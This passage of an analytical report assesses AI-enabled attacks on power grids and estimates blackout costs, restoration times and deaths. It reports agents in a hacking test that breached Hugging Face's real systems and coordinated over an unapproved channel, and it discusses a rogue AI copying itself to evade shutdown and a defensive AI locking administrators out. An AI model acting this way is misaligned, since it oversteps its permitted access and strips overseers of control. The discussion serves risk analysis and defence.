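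Those tests were simulated, and a simulated network may lack the alarms and watchful staff of a real one. The result is more worrying as evidence about the model's restraint than about its ability, since the model chose targets it had not been given. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI systems rival or surpass human experts in a growing number of fields, but expertise in software does not make an AI good at running a substation.

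The best evidence on coordination between AI agents comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

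This weakens GovAI's constraint somewhat. Hundreds of agents shared findings and worked towards the same end without a human manager, which is the kind of labour the attackers in Ukraine lacked. But they attacked one technology company, where one agent's discovery was useful to all the others. A hundred utilities have different networks and equipment, so much of what an agent learned at one wouldn't help at the next. The agents were also not very discreet. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An attacker who needs to stay hidden in a hundred places for months would have to be much more discreet.

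For grid equipment, the evidence is little more than warnings and CERT Polska's view that a language model helped write one of the erasing programs used in Poland. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale grid breach. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell that expanding the grid for AI data centres was giving attackers more targets.

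The warnings grew more urgent in August. US agencies warned about controllers made by Siemens, whose equipment is common in industry. Rankiteo's *Siemens and OpenAI*, a summary of a newspaper-style opinion piece, reports that President Trump declared a national emergency on 26 August over foreign threats to the power grid, particularly from foreign-made equipment and software. It also reports that a day later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread" within months.

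Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, though that doesn't make them wrong. A warning about one manufacturer's controllers is more relevant to GovAI's constraint, because a flaw in a common device lets an attacker reuse the same work at many sites. The attacker must still get into each network and learn what each controller does there. Opening a breaker with a stolen login is also much easier than predicting how a whole interconnection will respond, and no public test shows that an AI can make that prediction for a real grid.

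### Retaliation and the problem of proof

GovAI doubts that AI would make the most capable states much more dangerous. These states may already have the skills for a $100 billion attack, and outside an active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them.

Past attacks mostly fit this pattern. Russia attacked the Ukrainian grid while the two countries were in conflict. A Georgia Tech commentary attributes the Caracas blackout of January 2026 to manipulated control systems. That claim is disputed, but if it is true, the hackers struck during a military raid. The attack on Poland is a partial exception. Poland was not at war, and the attackers clearly meant to destroy equipment, but they did so little damage that nobody was likely to respond with force.

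A country can't retaliate until it knows who attacked it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attacks carried out with AI may be harder to trace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that stealthier attacks would weaken the threat of retaliation and so make attacks more likely. The UK and the EU took about seven months to publicly blame the FSB for the attack on Poland. AI could make attackers even harder to identify by removing traces of individual programmers' habits, which investigators use as clues.

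Unlike most intrusions, however, a blackout of 100 million Americans would lead the US government to put enormous effort into finding the culprit, and only a few states would be plausible suspects. The government might also act on less proof than a court would require. A state that hoped to stay anonymous would therefore be taking a great risk, and an innocent state that looked guilty would also be in danger.

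### If the AI acts for itself

The threat of retaliation that restrains a government might not restrain an AI that pursued its own goals against its developers' wishes, because the AI would have no cities or armies to lose. This is an inference, like most claims about such a system's motives. The risk of being shut down could still deter it, since a large blackout would likely prompt people to search for it.

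An AI attacker may also need electricity. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* notes that a new data centre can draw as much as a gigawatt and that operators try to run at close to full capacity around the clock. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists power disruptions among the most acute threats to these sites. At the fuel consumption given earlier for microgrids, a one-gigawatt data centre on diesel generators would burn about 6 million litres a day, or 200 tanker loads. Hardly any site could get that much fuel delivered during a region-wide blackout.

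But an AI may not need the whole data centre. If it could run on one megawatt, a single tanker load of fuel would last five days. It could also run outside the blackout area. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a scenario in which an AI copies itself to data centres around the world for redundancy. A week without power in the eastern United States would be an inconvenience for such a system, which could also choose when the blackout began.

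An AI's need for electricity is therefore a better safeguard against a permanent, worldwide collapse than against GovAI's scenario. An AI would also need people for a long time to repair lines, deliver fuel and make new chips, which gives it a reason not to wreck the economy. That would restrain it only if it planned far ahead and predicted correctly. It might expect a brief outage and cause a long one, because even the engineers who run the grid find cascades hard to predict.

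An AI could also cause a blackout without wanting one. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the test would be scored. They broke into a company for this trivial purpose, despite the possible consequences for OpenAI. An agent with access to a utility could likewise do damage while looking for information or trying to keep its access. Accidental damage would probably be smaller than GovAI's blackout, because the agent would not be aiming for the hundred targets that matter most. An agent that had not planned a blackout would also have no reason to sabotage the restart, so the crews would face conditions closer to those in Spain.

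A deliberate attack by an AI could be harder to end than one by a state. A government can agree to stop, or call off its hackers when it has made its point. If copies of an AI were running in many places, there might be nobody to negotiate with, and utilities would have to assume the interference would continue until they removed the attacker from their own equipment.

### AI for the defenders

Utilities can use the same technology to find their weaknesses before attackers do. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) combines data on software flaws, the layout of a network and the usual behaviour of attackers to predict which sequence of break-ins would do the most harm, so that the utility can fix those flaws first. The researchers tested their methods on a reconstruction of the 2015 Ukrainian network, based on public incident reports. This is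 a reasonable first test, though foreseeing a new attack is harder than recognising a famous one.

Small utilities need such tools most and have the least money for them. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and the leading AI companies to work together on fixing flaws, according to S&P Global. It also directed federal agencies to help local utilities and other small operators get AI security tools. The American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, has begun a programme to assess its members' security, with funding from the Department of Energy.

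*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason to think AI will benefit attackers more than defenders. If the strongest AI is expensive to run, a defender may be unable to afford it for every computer, while an attacker can afford to aim it at a few. The argument is strong for theft, where any victim will do. It is weaker for a blackout of 100 million people, because the attacker also has to pay to attack many targets, some of which will be well defended. Defenders can also share the cost. Once a manufacturer has used AI to find and fix a flaw in a relay, every utility with that relay can install the fix.

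Installing the fix is the slow part. The manufacturer of the relays in the Kyiv attack had released a patch 17 months earlier. A faulty update could disconnect a line or leave it unprotected, so technicians usually have to test the new software and arrange for another line to carry the power. They usually have to visit the substation too. If a utility has 1,000 devices with the same flaw and its technicians can update five a day, the job takes 200 working days. Even if AI shortened the search for the flaw from a year to an hour, installing the fix would take just as long.

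AI could therefore make the coming years more dangerous even if it is equally good at attack and defence, because both sides will know about more flaws than utilities can repair. In the meantime, utilities can make the flaws harder to reach by cutting unnecessary data connections, which takes much less time than replacing software and also blocks attacks through flaws that nobody has found yet. AI could also help utilities rank repairs, so that they fix the devices on cranking paths and at black-start units first.

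Defensive AI needs limits too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* discusses a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which a security AI pursues perfect security by removing administrators' access, and brings the systems it protects to a standstill. People then struggle to remove it because it has spread into firmware and backups. The playbook bases its cost estimate on Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion in damage to Puerto Rico. That estimate seems high for a fault that leaves the lines standing, if staff can still switch equipment by hand. The scenario is still a good reason to let a defensive AI raise alarms and propose changes, but not lock the control room out of the breakers.

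Defenders also have a coordination problem. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the US government has had poor coordination between agencies and weak central leadership even in smaller cyberattacks, and recommends an operations centre with clear authority. An attacker with AI agents might prepare a hundred break-ins under a single plan, while the hundred utilities under attack would have separate owners, lawyers and control rooms, and each would have to decide whether to tell the others what it had found.

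## An estimate of the damage that islands and restart would prevent

If attackers blacked out a large part of the United States, the damage would depend mainly on how many people kept their power and how long the rest waited for it. A simple model allows a rough comparison:

damage = cost per person-hour × people affected × average hours without power

The price, about $5.95 per person-hour, comes from GovAI's $100 billion scenario of a week-long blackout for 100 million people. Its 16.8 billion person-hours are roughly 12,000 times the upper bound of 1.35 million customer-hours for Ukraine in 2015. (Counting people in Ukraine instead of customers lowers the ratio to about 5,000.)

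In every case below, an attack threatens the electricity supply of the same 100 million people, and the cases differ only in what happens afterward. The restoration times are assumptions, and nobody knows how likely any of the cases is.

| What happens after the attack | Average hours without power | Billion person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators restore power as fast as Spain did in 2025 | 9 | 0.9 | $5 billion |
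| 60% returns evenly over one day, the rest over four more | 36 | 3.6 | $21 billion |
| The same, but planned islands keep half the people supplied | 18 | 1.8 | $11 billion |
| The same without islands, after two failed restarts of a day each | 84 | 8.4 | $50 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 168 | 16.8 | $100 billion |
| Power returns evenly over three weeks | 252 | 25.2 | $150 billion |
| Extra cost if 10 million people stay dark for 60 further days | 144 | 14.4 | $86 billion |

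The second row follows the pace of the British restoration standard. On average, 70% of people are without power during the first day and 20% over the next four days, so the average person loses 0.7 × 24 + 0.2 × 96 = 36 hours of power. The three-week row is in line with what Stockton expects for a whole American interconnection.

While all 100 million people are without power, each hour costs about $600 million, so a failed restart that delays recovery by a day adds $14 billion. In the last row, leaving a tenth of the people without power for two more months costs four times as much as the entire five-day blackout. An outage that long is likely only if equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, is broken.

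For comparison, about a million customers lose power in Murray and colleagues' larger model of sabotage, and an outage lasting a day would cause roughly $360 million in damage.

### Islands are worth most when the restart is slow

Planned islands save less when operators can restart the grid quickly. If a blackout would otherwise last three weeks, islands that keep half the people supplied reduce the cost from $150 billion to $75 billion. If operators can restore power in five days, the same islands save only $11 billion. A fast restart saves about $129 billion without islands and half that with them. Adding the separate savings would therefore overstate the combined benefit.

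The $11 billion estimate of prevented damage is probably too low, because surviving islands can also supply start-up power to their neighbours. If this let the half without power recover as fast as Spain did, the whole blackout would cost less than $3 billion. But the assumption that half the people keep their power is a guess. The multi-state islands that Stockton favours are still a proposal, and some of them might not survive an attack.

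Separating the grid as a precaution also has a cost, even if the warning turns out to be false. Suppose operators split the grid after a warning and have to disconnect a tenth of the people for two days because some islands are short of generation. That is 480 million person-hours without power, or about $2.9 billion. If the islands would save $11 billion in a collapse, the precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of a collapse is above about 27%. If they would save $75 billion, a 4% chance is enough. Operators who doubt they can restart the grid therefore have more reason to separate early.

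The same approach gives an idea of how much to spend beforehand. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year (an invented figure), a restart capability that cut the outage from three weeks to five days would be worth about $1.3 billion a year. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned power companies, estimated that US utilities would invest $1.1 trillion between 2025 and 2029, according to Utility Dive. That averages $220 billion a year, so even a very expensive restart programme would be a small part of the total.

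### When one flaw decides every island

Suppose engineers have divided the grid serving the 100 million people into ten islands of equal population, and each island has a 50% chance of collapsing in an attack. If the failures are independent, all ten collapse in about one attack in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If the same flaw determines whether each island collapses, all ten collapse in half of attacks.

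An island that collapses beside a working one can restart with outside help, so the expected damage is lower when failures are independent, even though five islands fail on average either way. Suppose people in collapsed islands wait 36 hours on average if at least one island survives, and 252 hours if none does. The expected damage is then about $11 billion when failures are independent and $75 billion when a single flaw determines whether all the islands fail.

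Real islands would fall somewhere in between, because they would use a mixture of equipment and the same flaw might disable one island but only slightly disrupt another. President Trump's emergency declaration in August focused on foreign-made equipment, but a domestic supplier whose equipment is in every island would create the same problem.

Attacks on separate power stations can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. *GRID-MRI* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) simulated attacks on a standard test grid with nine added solar plants. The grid easily survived the loss of any one plant. When six plants totalling 1,115 megawatts disconnected in a coordinated sequence, the generators lost synchronism and the grid collapsed. The estimated loss of performance was 3.7 times the sum of the losses from the separate attacks, and 4.1 times when all nine plants were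 attacked.

The collapse is more informative than the ratios. The researchers count performance as zero from the moment of collapse until the simulation ends, so a longer simulation would have produced higher ratios. The paper also mentions no automatic load shedding, although frequency fell to 58.8 Hz in the attack on six plants, which is low enough to trigger it on most American grids. The same researchers' review, *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), gives a ratio of nearly eight for simultaneous failures, but that ratio is based on an index whose formula already includes an amplifying effect.

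A study that removes one plant at a time would have found nothing wrong with this grid, so utilities should test combinations of plant losses.

### Does every hour cost the same?

The model's main simplification is its constant price for each megawatt-hour not supplied. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos also use a constant price, €8,000, for an 18-hour restoration. This is convenient, but the harm from each missing megawatt-hour is not the same in the first hour of a blackout as in the three-hundredth.

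Services fail one after another as their reserves run out. Chile requires mobile base stations to have at least four hours of backup power and the most important network centres to have 48 hours (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026, *Zero Energy Day*). RMI's *Power outages cost more than we account for* gives four to eight hours as the critical period for goods that must stay cold. Water stops when pumps have no power and tanks are empty. After a few days, generators begin to run short of diesel, and hospitals that had managed well until then may have to move their patients.

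But people also adapt, which lowers the cost. Gonzales and colleagues studied a nationwide blackout in Chile on 25 February 2025, when most customers lost power from mid-afternoon until around midnight. Card transactions fell by 35% that day, but shops recovered about half of the loss over the next four days. Car sales fell by 60% but later recovered nearly all of the loss, whereas supermarkets recovered less than half of theirs. Customers can postpone buying a car more easily than buying food, and they could postpone far fewer purchases in a three-week blackout.

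The review *Shedding light on the economic costs of long-duration power outages* (2023) notes that there is much less research on long outages than on short ones. Two studies are especially useful because they estimate the cost of the same kind of blackout at several lengths. Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, modelled the Chicago region served by the utility ComEd. Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025) used surveys to estimate the direct cost of an outage across Puerto Rico. The costs per person-hour below assume 10 million people in ComEd's area, or 2.5 for each of its 4 million customers, and 3.2 million in Puerto Rico, the figure given in the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Powerless* (2025).

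| Length of outage | ComEd: total | ComEd: per person-hour | Puerto Rico: total | Puerto Rico: per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1.8 billion | $7.50 | $1 billion | $13.00 |
| 3 days | $3.7 billion | $5.10 | – | – |
| 14 days | $15.2 billion | $4.50 | $5 billion | $4.70 |
| 30 days | – | – | $29 billion | $12.60 |

GovAI's price of about $6 is within the range of both studies. In both, the average hour costs less in a two-week outage than in a one-day outage. But in Puerto Rico, the price later rises again. Extending the outage from 14 to 30 days adds $24 billion, or about $20 for each additional person-hour, which is roughly five times the price between the first day and the fourteenth. Some of that increase may come from how people answer survey questions about a month without power, but one would expect the price to rise once savings, fuel and medicines run out.

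Applying the Puerto Rican prices to the earlier cases changes most of the estimates little. The five-day restoration rises from $21 billion to about $30 billion, the one with two failed restarts from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the three-week one from $150 billion to about $166 billion. The changes are small partly by luck, because higher prices on the first day and in the third week offset lower prices in between. The estimate changes much more for the 10 million people who stay without power for 60 more days. At $20 per person-hour, they add about $280 billion instead of $86 billion, assuming that the price stays at $20 well beyond the 30 days that the study covers. A constant price therefore understates the damage most when a minority of people wait months for power.

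### Why a bigger blackout may cost more per person

ComEd's figures for long outages also depend on help from outside the region. *Estimating the Economic Impacts of Widespread, Long-Duration Power Interruptions* (Larsen, Baik and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides from an earlier version of the study, measures losses against three months of normal activity. A 14-day blackout covers about 15% of that period but reduces regional output over the three months by 10.4%, which is about two-thirds of what the region would normally produce in those two weeks.

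That seems low for two weeks without electricity. The researchers asked customers how they would cope with a blackout that extended 20 miles around them. Most households said they would move away temporarily during a long one, and businesses said they would rent generators or transfer work elsewhere. These plans are sensible if the next city has power, but in a blackout affecting 100 million people, many would have nowhere nearby to go, and rental companies would soon run out of generators. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not limit the supply of rented generators.

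In the model, neighbouring counties also gain business when only part of the region loses power. A much larger blackout would leave fewer neighbours to take over the work, so its cost per person could be higher. High-income households lose relatively more than low-income ones in a one-day outage but less in a long one, possibly because richer people can more easily leave.

Other estimates are far above $6. The Lloyd's scenario works out at $27 per person-hour and includes closed ports, failed water pumps and rising mortality, according to Insurance Journal. A 24-hour blackout across Texas would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Berkeley Lab's separate tool for short outages. Spread over 30 million people and 24 hours, even $20 billion would be about $28 per person-hour.

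The five-day restoration would cost $98 billion at Lloyd's price instead of $21 billion, so the uncertainty in the price is as large as the difference between some of the cases. It matters less for comparing measures, because changing a constant price doesn't change the ratios between the cases.

Chile's data suggest a much lower price. If 18 million people lost power for eight hours, the $36–70 million in lost card transactions comes to at most 50 cents per person-hour. Gonzales and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because it omits lost factory production, discomfort and danger.

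They also found that the order of restoration can make a long outage look less damaging than it is. In a simple comparison between districts, economic activity fell by only about 0.1% for each additional percentage point of lost supply. The estimate rose to 1.9% after the researchers used the grid's layout and the restart times of power stations to correct for operators' priorities. They attribute the difference to operators' tendency to reconnect the places with the most to lose first. A good restoration order can therefore prevent more damage than the average number of hours without power suggests.

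### Deaths

None of these prices properly includes deaths, and it is uncertain how many people a blackout kills, even for Spain in 2025, where the outage was short and the weather mild. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared actual deaths with the number expected without the blackout. They estimate 167 additional deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The official count was seven. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase, which the researchers think is consistent with disruption to home nursing and care homes. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

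*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis by Spain's national monitoring system, found 147 additional deaths over the same three days, but the margin of error included zero. Eleven other days in the 162-day comparison period had a higher three-day excess. The margin of error for Konstantinoudis and Riou's full-week estimate also includes zero. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have without the outage, which is still a harm but not the same as losing years of life.

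If the estimate of 167 is right, Spain had about 0.4 additional deaths per million person-hours. At that rate, the five-day restoration of 100 million people would involve about 1,500 additional deaths, and GovAI's week-long blackout would involve nearly 7,000. Valuing each death at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use to weigh the cost of safety rules, would add $15 billion to the five-day case.

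That calculation probably understates the danger of a long or cold blackout, because two blackouts with the same number of person-hours can have very different death tolls. The 2021 Texas blackout totaled at most about 430 million person-hours, close to Spain's total in 2025. Texas's official death count was at least 210, thirty times Spain's. Fewer people lost power in Texas, but many of them went without it for longer and in freezing weather. Cold and storm damage would have killed some Texans anyway, so the outages do not explain the whole difference.

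Season and timing complicate other comparisons too. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that found non-accidental deaths rose by about 25% during the 2003 New York blackout, and that deaths from all causes rose by about 11% in the three days after a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019. Another study of the Tokyo area, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, found little effect on mortality. A typhoon can kill people without cutting off their electricity, so the effect of the outage is difficult to isolate.

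### How AI could weaken each measure

The table lists what each measure limits and what defeats it. The last column applies two arguments about AI to the grid. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. *Tipping the Scales* warns that future systems could carry out entire attacks at machine speed and scale. Both arguments concern cyberattacks in general, so applying them to grid equipment is an inference.

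| Measure | What it limits | What defeats it | Does AI make this easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | How far frequency falls | High voltage, or a fall too fast for the relays | Perhaps, if AI can predict how a particular grid will respond |
| Planned islands | How many people lose power | Too little generation inside, or one flaw in many islands | Yes, by finding shared flaws and entering more utilities |
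| Microgrids | Harm at hospitals and other vital sites | Lack of fuel, water or staff, or identical weak settings | Yes for weak settings, hardly at all for fuel |
| Black start | How long a grid with dark neighbours stays down | Units that fail together, or an intruder who interrupts the restart | Yes, by interfering with many restarts at once |
| Outside-in restoration | How long a partial blackout lasts | Neighbours that are also dark | Yes, if AI helps coordinate a much wider attack |
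| Manual operation | Dependence on the control system | Too few crews, or no way to talk to them | Yes, because attacks could grow faster than the workforce |
| Checking relays before reconnecting | Damage during the restart | Missing records, too few specialists or pressure to hurry | Partly, by reducing the work of studying each type of relay |
| Spare transformers | How long people wait after equipment breaks | More damage than the spares can cover | Only if AI can break equipment at many sites |

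These measures also depend on one another. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* points out that damaged equipment and missing digital support limit operators' ability to form islands and restore power. Losing the telephones, for example, would weaken manual operation, black start and relay checks at the same time, so a utility that counts these as three separate protections would overestimate its safety.

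AI changes the physical limits least. Replacing a transformer can take a year, but one that survives an attack does not need replacing, and Johansmeyer (2025) notes that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. If an attack leaves the equipment intact, the extra $86 billion cost of some people waiting two more months is unlikely, and the total cost depends mainly on how many restarts fail. Doubling the backup generation in ComEd's area would help after any kind of blackout. In the earlier version of the Chicago model, it reduced the $17.1 billion loss from a 14-day outage by about $1.9 billion, after subtracting the cost of buying and running the generators.
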